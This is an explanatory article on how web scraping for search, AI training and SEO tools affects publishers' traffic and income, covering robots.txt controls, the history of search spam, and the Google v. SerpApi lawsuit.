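# Web scraping for AI training and its effect on search engines, publishers and website traffic

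## How crawling, search traffic and publisher income are connected

Web scraping is the automated copying of content from web pages, whether or not the site agrees to it. Search engines have relied on it since the 1990s, because they can only search pages they have already copied. Companies that build AI systems now copy many of the same pages, partly to train models and partly to look up information when a user asks a question. Firms that sell search-marketing software copy both websites and search engines' results. Publishers, from national newspapers to hobby forums, object to some of this copying but depend on the rest for their readers. People who argue about scraping often fail to distinguish between collecting pages, training a model on them, and showing an AI-written answer in place of a list of links, though each affects a publisher's income differently.

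### From crawl to income

Suppose a gardening magazine publishes an article on clearing weeds from a lawn. (The magazine and all its figures below are imaginary.) The article cannot appear in search results until a crawler requests it from the magazine's server. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically by following links or lists of addresses. Google runs its crawlers on thousands of machines at once and aims to fetch as many pages as it can on each visit without overwhelming the site. Its crawlers can also check whether a page has changed since the last visit, so the server doesn't have to resend an unchanged page.

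The engine then adds the article to its search index, a stored, searchable copy of web pages. When somebody types a query, the engine retrieves candidates from the index and ranks them. Microsoft, in *How Bing delivers search results*, says Bing ranks pages with a machine-learning model that learns from examples of ideal results which features of a page best predict its usefulness. The training signals include how people behave on Bing and how human judges rate pages. The results page lists the highest-ranked pages, usually with a short extract from each, called a snippet. If the searcher clicks, the magazine receives a referral, a visit that arrives through a link on another site. The magazine can earn money only after the searcher arrives, by showing advertisements or persuading the reader to subscribe.

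No contract governed this arrangement. Search engines copied pages without paying, and publishers accepted this because it brought them readers. Either side could end the arrangement, the publisher by blocking the crawler or the engine by dropping the site. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, explains in *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) that when fewer readers click through to a publisher's site, fewer click on ads and fewer subscribe. But the engines never promised any number of visits. The terms for reusing the copies also stayed vague, which mattered little while the engines' main product was a list of links.

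A simple formula ties the steps together:

income = searches × clicks per search × pages per visit × revenue per 1,000 page views ÷ 1,000

"Searches" here means searches whose results page links to the site, and "clicks per search" is the site's click-through rate, the share of those searches that end in a click on the link. If the magazine's article appears in 100,000 searches and draws 0.3 clicks per search, it gets 30,000 visits. At 1.5 pages per visit, the magazine serves 45,000 page views, and at $15 per 1,000 page views it earns $675. The last term, income per page view, includes subscriptions as well as advertising. If one reader subscribes for every 5,000 page views and pays $50, the nine new subscribers bring in $450, or $10 per 1,000 page views, and advertising brings in the other $5.

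Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the income. If clicks per search fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the $675 would become $337.50. A rise in one term can offset a fall in another. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many results pages. It says in *AI features and your website* that people who click from these pages are more likely to spend longer on the site they reach, which could raise pages per visit or revenue per page. But if clicks per search fell from 0.3 to 0.2, each remaining visitor would have to read 2.25 pages instead of 1.5 to keep the magazine's income the same. A field experiment in 2026 measured how far clicks fall.

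### The kinds of crawler

Most crawlers look much alike in a server's logs, but their operators use the copied content differently. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) groups AI companies' crawlers by the role each company documents for them. The table uses this grouping and adds the two kinds of crawler that serve search marketing.

| Kind | What the operator does with the copy | Examples | Visits sent back |
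|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Builds a search engine's index | Googlebot, Bingbot | Yes, through results-page links |
| Training crawler | Collects pages to train AI models | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), CCBot (Common Crawl) | None directly |
| Retrieval crawler | Builds the index an AI assistant searches when it answers | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | Some, through cited links |
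| User-triggered fetch | Reads a page because a user has just asked something | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User | Some, if the user follows a link |
| SEO crawler | Studies sites for software that helps its customers rank higher | Crawlers of SEO tool companies | None directly |
| Results-page scraper | Copies the search engine's page of results | Rank trackers, which record where a site appears for chosen queries | None |

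A retrieval crawler does nearly the same work as a search crawler, but an AI system, rather than a person, reads the results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026) quotes Microsoft staff, who say that a search index helps people decide what to read, whereas an AI system that draws on an index "commits to an answer". The number of user-triggered fetches grows with the assistant's audience, not with the size of the site. A results-page scraper puts load on the search engine's servers and none on the publisher's, so the publisher may not know that the scraper exists.

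The categories also overlap. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away its archive of the web, supplies pages to AI developers who never visit the sites themselves. According to Cloudflare, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for different purposes, while Google and Microsoft use the same crawler for several purposes. This causes problems, according to a document from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards and related papers. A site owner states a preference when the page is crawled, but a company may use the copy in several ways, some of them much later, or may have obtained it from someone else's crawl.

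### robots.txt

Owners state those preferences mainly in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. It works by name. Each request from a crawler carries a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the program, and the owner writes groups of rules under the names in question. The gardening magazine's file might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
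Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The asterisk group closes the drafts folder to every crawler without a group of its own. The GPTBot group closes the whole site, except for the press pages, to OpenAI's training crawler. Mehri and colleagues explain that a crawler that follows the standard reads only the group that best matches its name, and uses the asterisk group only if no named group matches. An owner can therefore open pages by mistake. If the magazine added a group for Bingbot that mentioned only its printing pages, the drafts folder would open to Bingbot. Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path takes precedence, so the press pages stay open to GPTBot. A site with no robots.txt file places no restrictions on crawlers.

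The standard says that these rules "are not a form of access authorization". Compliance is voluntary and varies with the kind of crawler. Google promises that its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect robots.txt on automatic crawls. It treats user-triggered fetches separately, and Google's *Changelog* for November 2026 confirms that at least one program in that group, APIs-Google, ignores the file. A user-agent string doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone can write "Googlebot" in it. Careful site owners therefore also check the sender's network address, and those who want to block a crawler need a firewall or a similar filter.

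To opt out of AI training, websites have had to list each company's crawler by name and add new ones as they appear. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support one shared robots.txt entry for opting out. It is not yet in force. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early in 2027, with no date from the other two. Cooper (2026) observes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the entry is not an official standard. She also finds it notable that the proposal has no equivalent for search, although the two companies that hold almost the whole web search market support it.

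### One Googlebot, two uses

Googlebot collects the lawn article once, and Google can use the copy for both an ordinary link and an AI-written answer. Google's guide for site owners explains how such answers are produced in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search interface. The ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from the ordinary search index, a step known in the trade as grounding, and a model then writes a response from those pages and attaches links. The model also generates related queries. In Google's example, a person who asks how to fix a weedy lawn may set off background searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The magazine's article could therefore contribute to an answer even if it does not rank for the words the person typed.

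Google's search results and AI features use the same index, so a robots.txt rule that blocks Googlebot keeps a site out of both. Google defended this design by saying that AI is "integral to how Search functions". Site owners could also tag individual pages with nosnippet, which withholds the extract, or noindex, which removes the page from results, but these tags also damage or remove the ordinary search listing. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, calls this an all-or-nothing choice.

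Google introduced the Google-Extended setting in September 2023, in *An update on web publisher controls*. Site owners write it into robots.txt as though it were a crawler, but Google's list of crawlers shows that no separate program has that name. Google's existing crawlers still fetch the pages, and the setting limits what Google does with them afterwards. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, it covers the training of Google's Gemini models and the grounding of answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, a service for businesses that build on Google's models. It does not keep pages out of the AI answers in Google Search, which appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google told a British parliamentary committee that the setting does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search.

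In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch in Search Console, the dashboard where owners manage their sites' presence in Google. Under Google's current guide, a site must be included through that switch to appear in Search's AI features. If a site opts out, those features neither use its text nor link to it. Google's *Search generative AI control* adds that the choice is not a ranking signal elsewhere in Search and does not affect training, for which owners still need Google-Extended. A publisher who wants search links without AI uses therefore has to set both controls. Neither control removes content from a model already trained on it. PPC Land reports that Google told the British competition regulator it could not feasibly remove content it had already put into the models behind its search answers.

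### Four ways scraping can do harm

Crawling costs a site money even if it does no other harm. Each request uses bandwidth and processing time but earns no advertising income, because programs do not look at advertisements. Any crawler can cause this harm, whether it fetches pages for search, training, retrieval, SEO or a burst of user requests, and its speed and depth matter more than its purpose. Crawling twenty years of archives can cost the site more than repeatedly crawling the front page, because servers cache popular pages but have to generate rarely requested ones afresh. Crawler operators can reduce the load. Google's crawlers, for instance, accept a signal from an overloaded server that tells them when to return.

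Answers can also replace visits. A publisher loses readers this way only when an answer is displayed, so an unused copy in a company's archive takes none away. Retrieval crawlers and user-triggered fetches supply material for these answers directly, as does a search crawler when the engine uses its index to write summaries. A training crawler contributes less directly, because it collects material for a model that may later answer from what it has learned, without consulting any page. In the formula, an AI Overview can reduce clicks per search, while a chatbot that people use instead of a search engine reduces the number of searches. Opting out gives a single publisher limited protection. Google warns that content from other sites will remain in its AI features and may resemble what the publisher has withdrawn. The gardening magazine could remove its article from the overview and still lose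 the click to a summary of its rivals' advice.

A copied article can take search traffic from the original. If someone scrapes the lawn article, republishes it with the wording changed and ranks above the magazine, readers still visit a website, but the copier earns the money. The crawlers in the table are not usually the direct cause, since a copier can use any scraper and give it any name. Training crawlers contribute indirectly because they supply text to models that make rewording easy, and results-page scrapers can show a copier which subjects are worth copying. Search engines have an interest in stopping this, and Google's spam policies forbid publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, but a search engine that finds two similar articles still has to work out which came first.

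The last harm comes from the publishers' own defences. An owner who sees costs without visits may block crawlers or put the site's pages behind a login. Any crawler can prompt this, but the most obvious cause is crawlers that send no visitors back, such as those that collect data for AI training or SEO tools. Broad restrictions also block crawlers that the owner had no objection to, including those of small search engines and archives, and searchers can then no longer find some pages. Owners will not block all crawlers equally. The magazine loses no search visits by blocking GPTBot, whereas blocking Googlebot puts the whole $675 at risk, so it has good reason to block the newer crawlers and keep admitting Google's.

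## Spam and scraped copies in the search engines of 1995 to 2011

Critics of AI scraping often compare it with the search engines of the past, and most describe those engines favorably. RightsTech's *How web scraping actually works* (2025) describes search and AI as equally dependent on enormous scraping operations, with only search benefiting the sites it copies. A workshop position paper, *The context of scraping control*, calls the old relationship between publishers and search engines "a simple and rather fortuitous mutualistic affair". AFP's *As AI data scrapers sap websites' revenues, some fight back* (2025) gives a similar history.

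The opposite claim, that aggressive scraping ruined earlier search engines and the sites they listed, draws on several complaints. Some date from the period, when AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s, told site owners on its help page that filling its index with misleading pages, if nobody stopped it, "would make Web indexes worthless". Others come from current worries about AI. Joost, in *AI optimization is replaying early SEO just faster*, thinks AI content is repeating the manipulation of early search. Tech Policy Press' *Creepy AI crawlers are turning the internet into a haunted house* blames today's crawlers for making websites slow and expensive to run, and chatbot answers for lost readers. Schneier on Security's *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (2024) warns that people will eventually stop writing for the open web.

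Put as arguments about the past, these complaints come to four:

- Overload. Scrapers use server capacity that human visitors need. With enough scrapers, pages load slowly or not at all. Therefore scraping made sites worse, or too expensive to run.
- Displaced originals. Anyone can republish a scraped article at almost no cost. Search engines cannot reliably tell the copy from the original and sometimes rank the copy higher. Therefore copies took readers and income from the people who did the work.
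- Gamed rankings. Marketers used automated tools to harvest search results and work out what the engines rewarded. They then built pages to match. Therefore harvesting filled the results with pages that existed only to rank.
- Lost visits. Publishers put work on the open web because it brings them readers. A service that copies the work and answers questions itself keeps those readers. Therefore publishers lost their reason to publish, and search engines had less worth finding.

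### Keyword spam and link farms

The earliest web search engines ranked pages mainly by their words. Metaxas, in *On the Evolution of Search Engine Rankings*, explains the method, which came from older research on searching document collections. The engine gave each word on a page a weight:

weight = occurrences on the page × rarity across the index

The search engine adjusted word weights so that long pages had no advantage, then ranked pages by how closely they matched the query. Rare words counted most because they are better clues to a page's subject. Spammers could therefore raise a page's ranking by filling it with rare keywords, a practice known as keyword stuffing. Some hid the words from readers or used cloaking, which means sending the crawler a different page from the one people see.

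AltaVista was an obvious target for spam because anyone could submit a page through its "add URL" form. In *What Altavista thinks of us*, a post on a webmasters' forum, Brett_Tabke (2000) quoted an article in which the company's chief technology officer said roughly 95% of the pages submitted this way were spam. This second-hand figure counts submitted pages. AltaVista said it removed the spam, so the share that searchers saw must have been much lower. Metaxas cites a 2004 estimate that at least 8% of all indexed pages were spam.

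AltaVista barred repeat offenders from submitting pages and tried to shut out their software. Abadi, Bharat and colleagues (2001) patented an early form of the CAPTCHA in *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. The server generates random characters and turns them into a riddle that the person requesting access must answer. AltaVista still allowed some automation, and told site owners in *Adding Pages or URLs to the Index* that it also accepted addresses from two outside submission services.

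Other engines looked for evidence that a page's owner could not simply type in. Lycos, which became very popular in late 1996, counted how many sites linked to a site and treated each link as a vote. Spammers responded with link farms, clusters of sites under one owner that all linked to each other. Google's PageRank, which its inventors published in 1998, made the votes unequal:

score of a page = (1 − t) ÷ N + t × the sum, over all pages linking to it, of (score of the linking page ÷ number of links on that page)

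Here N is the number of pages in the index and t is a fixed fraction, commonly 0.85. Suppose a spammer builds 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the page he wants to promote. If the average page scores 1, each of the spammer's 1,000 pages scores 0.15, and together they raise the promoted page's score to about 128. Suppose also that a famous botanical garden's page, with a score of 10,000 and 20 links on it, links to the imaginary gardening magazine. That one link adds 0.85 × 10,000 ÷ 20, or 425, to the magazine's score, although a simple count of these links would favor the spammer's page by 1,000 to 1.

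A link farm could overcome this resistance if the promoted page also linked back to all 1,000 farm pages. Some of the page's score would then return to it, raising it to about 460 and putting it ahead of the magazine. PageRank made link farms harder to use but not useless, and it made links from pages with a real reputation worth acquiring. Site owners could buy these links or swap them, and Metaxas describes open invitations to exchange links with any site above a minimum PageRank. Some spammers invented awards for good web design because each winner would display a badge that linked back to them. Others built a decent site on an unrelated subject and used its reputation to promote something else, which worked because PageRank gave each page one score for all topics.

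Metaxas concludes that spammers quickly found an answer to every new ranking idea. This is good evidence that marketers gamed the rankings, but weaker evidence that scraping search results was the cause. He reports that outsiders worked out the engines' secret formulas by experiment and reverse engineering, and programs that collect results pages, as rank trackers do today, speed up such experiments. But keyword stuffers only had to know that the engine counted words, and anyone could read how PageRank worked. Most of this spam also didn't involve copying other people's pages.

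### Why AltaVista lost its users

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation launched AltaVista in December 1995 to show off its hardware. According to an obituary quoted by Muffett in *A Eulogy For AltaVista, The Google Of Its Time*, it indexed around 20 million pages when 2 million seemed a lot. By 1997 it was receiving more than 80 million hits a day. In February 2003 the advertising company Overture bought it for $140 million. Less than four years earlier, the internet company CMGI had paid about $2.3 billion in stock and cash for 83% of it. The dot-com crash explains part of the fall in price, but AltaVista had also lost its place in search.

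Many accounts blame AltaVista's owners for its decline. Tedium (2020) argues that DEC treated AltaVista as a marketing tool and did not see until too late that search was a business in itself. Compaq acquired AltaVista when it bought DEC in 1998, and sold most of AltaVista to CMGI in 1999. That year AltaVista became a portal, a home page with news, shopping and financial information around the search box, and launched a $120 million marketing campaign. Techdirt's *The Decline And Fall Of AltaVista* (2003), which summarises a Boston Globe article, says that the portal came too late and distracted the company from search, which it expected to make less money. SmartData Collective quotes Don Dodge, a former director of engineering at AltaVista, as saying that the company "should have been the 'Google' of today."

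Google's ranking is the other common explanation. In Computational Complexity's *AltaVista versus Google* (2013), a computer scientist recalls testing search engines in the late 1990s by looking for the home page of the hotel chain Holiday Inn. AltaVista failed, and Google listed the page first. This is one user's memory, but an engine that mostly matches words would be expected to have this weakness, because thousands of legitimate pages mention Holiday Inn, some of them more often than the chain's own home page does. Spam made this existing problem worse.

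*AltaVista, Google and least effort* disputes that Google was evidently the better system at the start. It argues that people could get reasonably good results from Google after a few hours of learning, whereas getting the best from AltaVista took several days of study and practice. This is compatible with the explanation that Google ranked pages better, since a ranking that puts the right page first also spares the user from learning complicated search commands.

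The timing suggests that bad management alone did not drive AltaVista's users away. In 2000, after AltaVista had changed owners twice and become a portal, 17.7% of internet users still used it and 7% used Google, by Media Metrix's count. Users left in large numbers once a better search engine was available, and AltaVista's owners had spent the intervening years on things other than search. Spam probably helped Google by making its ranking more valuable, but none of these accounts lists scrapers as a cause of AltaVista's decline.

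### Server load in eBay v. Bidder's Edge

The best contemporary evidence on overload comes from eBay's lawsuit against Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees whose site let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The companies failed to agree on a licence, and in late 1999 eBay blocked 169 network addresses that it thought Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from, and eBay sued. In *eBay, Inc. vs. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (2000), the United States District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop the crawling until the case came to trial.

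The companies disagreed mainly about how Bidder's Edge should crawl eBay's site. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query the site only when a Bidder's Edge user ran a search. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings systematically into its own database to speed up searches and alert users to new bids. The court noted that eBay's method would put less load on eBay's system and produce more accurate listings.

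Bidder's Edge admitted to sending eBay 80,000 to 100,000 requests a day, while eBay's users ran about 10 million searches a day. By eBay's estimate, the crawler accounted for at most 1.53% of requests and 1.10% of the data transferred. eBay claimed damages of $45,323 to $61,804 over ten months. The court found the calculation flawed because eBay had assumed that the crawler always ran at its peak rate, and had charged Bidder's Edge a share of its total costs instead of the extra cost of the crawling. eBay identified no service disruption and offered no evidence of lost customers or revenue.

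eBay won mainly because of what might happen next. The court reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could continue, other auction aggregators would do the same, and that together they could slow the site or bring it down. This was not far-fetched. Bidder's Edge had resumed listing eBay's auctions after it learned that other aggregators were listing them, and twenty more crawlers of the same size would have added roughly 30% to eBay's requests. Still, the court was making a forecast. It also held that using even a small part of eBay's capacity without permission was an injury, and legal critics objected that such rulings removed the traditional requirement of harm from the law of trespass.

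The overload argument is therefore sound in principle, but at least in this case, no damage was measured. The search engines were not the offenders. According to the evidence before the court, Yahoo!, Google, Excite and AltaVista all appeared to respect robots.txt, which eBay used to refuse unauthorised crawlers. eBay and its opponent each told the judge that the internet would cease to function if the other won, but he suspected that it would survive and keep growing either way.

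### Scraper sites, content farms and Panda

There is better evidence that copies displaced originals, and most of it comes from the end of the period. If a scraper site had republished the gardening magazine's article on lawn weeds, the two pages would contain the same words, so an engine could not separate them by comparing their text with the query. It had to use other signals, such as links, the reputation of the whole site or when its crawler first found each page. The copier could have the advantage on all of these. It could trade or buy links, and if the crawler visited its site first, the copy would look older than the original. Software that detects duplicates helps only partly, because the resemblance between two documents does not show which came first. *Altavista Search Engine Patents Approved*, a forum thread started by msgraph (2001), discusses AltaVista's patented method for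 measuring that resemblance.

The copier made its money from advertising. If a copy took 20,000 of the article's 30,000 visits, the magazine would lose $450 of its $675. The copier might earn only $100, at one page per visit and $5 per 1,000 page views. But it paid nobody to write the article, and it could use a program to copy ten thousand more.

Content farms had the same source of income but a different method, publishing large numbers of cheap articles on subjects that people often searched for. The best known was eHow, owned by Demand Media. eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International* describes its articles as a mixture of solid and low-quality work. Content farms generally commissioned their own articles, so their success is evidence of gamed rankings rather than of scraping.

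Complaints about search spam peaked in January 2011. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* lists several articles by well-known technology writers, including Jeff Atwood's "Trouble In the House of Google" and Marco Arment's post on Google's "decreasingly useful, spam-filled web search". Fortune's *What ever happened to PageRank* (2011) asked how so much spam got through if nobody links to it. Most of the evidence was anecdotal. One Search Engine Land columnist compared Google and Bing on 20 searches and found little difference between them, but the sample was too small to be conclusive, and both could still have been bad.

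Google's own actions are more persuasive evidence. Search Influence's *Google “Farmer” Update* reports that at the end of January Google changed its ranking of some programming searches to put Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other original sources above the sites that scraped them. The change suggests that scraped copies had been ranking above the originals.

A much larger change followed on 24 February, when Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced an update, later known as Panda, that "noticeably impacts 11.8% of our queries". The update, at first only in the United States, lowered the rankings of sites that added little for users, copied content from other websites or were "just not very useful", and raised those of sites with original research, reporting and analysis. *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (Weintraub, 2011)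 presented it as a move against content farms. Google also reported that Panda dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites that users of a browser extension most often hid from their search results, although it had not used their choices to build the update.

In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all searches in English and began, in some cases, to use data on sites that users had hidden from their results. These new signals affected about 2% of American queries. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda affected 6–9% of queries in most other languages.

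Panda noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of queries, for better or worse. That figure is not the share of searches that scraping had spoiled, because Google did not separate copies from thin but original pages. Some sites that lost rank were neither, and Search Engine Land's *Lookback* notes that Panda reached well beyond content farms. Panda also failed to solve the copying problem. Wikipedia's *Google Panda* records that soon after the launch, site owners filled Google's forum with complaints that scrapers were outranking them, and that Google asked the public for examples to help it detect scrapers. The evidence supports the claim that copies displaced originals often enough to make Google change its ranking, but it does not show how much income the original publishers lost or that search as a whole collapsed.

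### Google's complaint about Bing

Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results. It became suspicious in 2010 after a search on Google for the misspelled word "torsoraphy" returned results for tarsorrhaphy, a form of eyelid surgery. Microsoft's Bing did not correct the spelling, yet it listed the same Wikipedia page at the top. In October, Google's engineers noticed that Bing's first ten results were overlapping with Google's more often across a wide range of searches.

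Search Engine Land reports that, to find the cause, Google invented about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each. Starting on 17 December, about 20 engineers ran the queries at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar and a feature called Suggested Sites switched on, and clicked the planted results. By 31 December Bing was showing some of the same pages, and it eventually did so for seven to nine of the queries.

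Microsoft replied in Bing's *Setting the record straight*: "We do not copy results from any of our competitors. Period. Full stop." Bing said it used anonymous records of what people clicked as one of more than a thousand inputs to its ranking, and called the test a form of click fraud. AFP's *Microsoft riled by charge Bing is a copy cat* (2011) quotes Harry Shum, a Microsoft vice president, dismissing the test as "a spy-novelesque stunt".

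Cutts replied for Google in *My thoughts on this week's debate*. He pointed to a Microsoft research paper whose authors worked out how search engines' web addresses recorded a click on a spelling suggestion, and extracted about 3 million pairs of queries and corrections from three months of browser logs. This looked to Cutts like deliberate mining of Google's work. He also asked why Microsoft didn't drop the signal if it mattered so little.

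The test shows that clicks on Google's results influenced Bing's ranking, but not how much they influenced ordinary searches, because Bing had almost no other data for a made-up word. Even for made-up words, the planted page usually didn't appear. Cutts replied that Google had used rare queries because they were the easiest to test, and that it suspected the practice affected many other queries.

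Bing was learning from users who had already searched on Google, rather than scraping Google's results pages in the usual sense. Google therefore lost neither the visit nor any server capacity, and Google's head of ranking was reluctant to call the practice illegal for a similar reason. The dispute also did not involve marketers, so it does little to support the argument about gamed rankings. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, worried more about variety. Yahoo had recently switched to Bing's results, which left the United States with two main sources of search results, and now one seemed to be borrowing from the other.

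### Visits and the reason to publish

The argument that scraping reduces visits to publishers applies least to this period, because search engines still sent readers to the sites they copied. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says the threat to this exchange of content for traffic comes from AI tools, which may no longer send visitors. Scraper sites diverted some visits to other websites, but readers still had to click on a search result.

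The web also kept growing: AltaVista indexed 20 million pages in 1995, and the largest indexes held tens of billions by 2013. These counts include spam and copies, so they don't prove that good writing increased, but they make it hard to argue that search engines had removed the reason to publish. Schneier on Security makes that argument about AI systems that compose their own answers, and only as a prediction.

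## SEO tools and the scraping of Google's results

In the 1990s, marketers relied largely on experiments to work out how search engines ranked pages. Marketers now subscribe to SEO tools. The companies behind these tools crawl websites to learn which pages link to which, and scrape Google's results pages to learn where sites rank. AI companies now buy scraped results too, and Google has responded with technical barriers and a lawsuit.

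### Link maps and rankings

Google counts links when it ranks pages, but it shows site owners only the links that point to their own sites. Ahrefs and Semrush, two of the largest SEO tool companies, crawl the web to record links and sell data that covers other sites too. If a gardening magazine ranks below a rival, its editor can look up which sites link to the rival's article and ask them for a link too.

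Ahrefs advertises its crawler as one of the most active on the web, though SEO tools' share of crawler traffic varies from site to site. Ahrefs says its crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site owner who objects to the load can block it without losing any search visits.

SEO tools have to get rankings from Google itself. Rank trackers check positions by location and device (Rijo, 2026, *Rank tracker*), because Google may show a phone user in Leeds different results from a desktop user in Boston. A company that tracks thousands of keywords for each client can't do this by hand, so it loads results pages automatically, which Google's policies forbid, and it or its supplier disguises the requests as ordinary people's searches.

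### Why AI companies buy the same data

The developer of an AI assistant can build its own search index, which is slow and expensive, or get a list of pages from a company that already has an index. Google's is the largest. According to aggregoctt's *Google lobs lawsuit at search result scraping firm SerpApi*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, this is why companies such as Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, pay for second-hand Google results.

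SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, with about 42 employees, is one of the sellers of scraped Google results. A customer's program sends it a query, and SerpApi runs the search on Google and returns the results as structured data. According to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), SerpApi's customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity. Rank trackers and AI companies can buy the same product, though rank trackers use the order of the results and AI companies mainly use the addresses and snippets.

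Google offers little official access to its search results. Its Custom Search API, which lets programs run searches, costs $5 per 1,000 queries and allows at most 10,000 queries a day. Each query returns up to ten results, so a rank tracker collecting the first 100 results per keyword could check only 1,000 keywords a day. The API also returns a plain list, without the ads, information boxes and AI Overviews that a searcher sees. Google has closed it to new customers and will shut it down on 1 January 2027. A separate Google service searches the full web, but only partners with an agreement can use it.

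Microsoft, once the main alternative to Google, shut down its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025 and directed customers to a service that feeds Bing's results to an AI model on Microsoft's own platform. SerpApi charges about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, roughly two to five times Google's price. Novaknown argues that customers pay the higher price because Google won't sell them the volume they need.

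### The end of "num=100"

For years, anyone could add "num=100" to the address of a Google results page and see 100 results instead of the usual ten. Few ordinary searchers needed this, but it let rank trackers collect the top 100 sites with one request. Google stopped supporting the setting in September 2025 (on the 14th, according to PPC Land), so the same list took ten requests. Semrush confirmed that the cost of a full analysis had risen tenfold. DataForSEO, which supplies search data to other tools, built a workaround that cut costs by 80%, but Google blocked it within five days. Later that month, Google limited one of SerpApi's faster services to three ordinary results.

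Site owners soon saw a drop in the impressions reported by Google's Search Console, which counts how many times a link to a site appeared on a results page that somebody loaded. Tyler Gargula of the marketing agency Locomotive examined 319 sites and found that 87.7% of them had at least some drop in reported impressions after the change.

Automated searches would explain the losses. Suppose that 1,000 people a day search for a way to clear weeds and see the gardening magazine's article in fifth place. The article also ranks 60th for twenty other queries, and no human searcher gets as far as the sixth page. If fifty tools check each of those twenty queries daily and load 100 results every time, they add another 1,000 impressions. Search Console reports:

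| | Tools load 100 results | Tools load 10 results |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Average position | 32.5 | 5 |
| Clicks | 300 | 300 |
| Click-through rate | 15% | 30% |

The magazine's readers behave the same way in both columns. Many site owners reported this pattern of fewer impressions and better average positions in September 2025, which is good evidence that Google's statistics had included bots, though it doesn't show how many. Google was also rolling out a spam update in the same weeks, which could account for some of the losses. Still, when click-through rates are compared across that month, the earlier figures may have been too low, especially for pages that ranked far down.

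Google said only that it did not formally support the setting. It is reasonable to infer that Google wanted to hinder scrapers, given how quickly it blocked DataForSEO's workaround. It may also have wanted cleaner statistics, or have been targeting AI companies more than rank trackers. The change made deep scraping more expensive but not impossible.

### Blocked requests and false results

Google's defences against scrapers became much more effective in 2026. In *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*, Rijo (2026) reports the account of Ray Grieselhuber, whose company DemandSphere sells rankings data. Grieselhuber says that in July American authorities, apparently with Google's help, seized a large network that scrapers used to route their requests. The network's parent company disputes the allegations behind the seizure. Blocking intensified from about 11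 September. Schwartz (2026) noticed the change at about the same time in *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools*, and in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* he was surprised that many tools were still struggling on 12 October.

Google also began sending wrong results to some automated visitors. DemandSphere found them on roughly 11% of the pages it collected each day. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*, another vendor, Nozzle, found them on 8% of pages, and on 58.6% of those the customer's tracked site had dropped out of the top ten. By these figures, nearly 5% of Nozzle's pages falsely showed a customer's site dropping out. A false page damages a ranking report more than a blocked request does, because a blocked request leaves a visible gap.

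Grieselhuber believes Google wants to stop AI companies from using its results to answer questions. He is guessing at the motive, and he sells the data that Google is withholding. But his explanation fits the timing better than a sudden objection to rank trackers, which have scraped Google for years.

### Google v. SerpApi

The lawsuit concerns SearchGuard, an anti-bot system that Google launched in January 2025. SearchGuard sends unfamiliar visitors a small test that a person's browser completes without the person noticing. Programs that send searches in bulk usually fail the test, and Google refuses them the results. Google says the system took tens of thousands of hours of work and millions of dollars. SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but Google says SerpApi soon got past it by making automated searches look human.

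Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, which had heard eBay's case 25 years earlier. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025), Google's general counsel said that SerpApi was overriding the wishes of websites and copyright owners about who may use their material. In its complaint, Google called SerpApi's business model "parasitic" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results*, 2025).

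An ordinary copyright claim would have been difficult, because most of a results page is either other people's work or plain fact. Google relied instead on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with film and software piracy in mind. Section 1201 forbids getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work and, separately, supplying tools or services for doing so. The lock must control access to the work and operate with the copyright owner's authority. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act. SerpApi, which has reported annual revenue of a few million dollars, calculated from Google's own count of its searches that the minimum damages would be $7.06 trillion.

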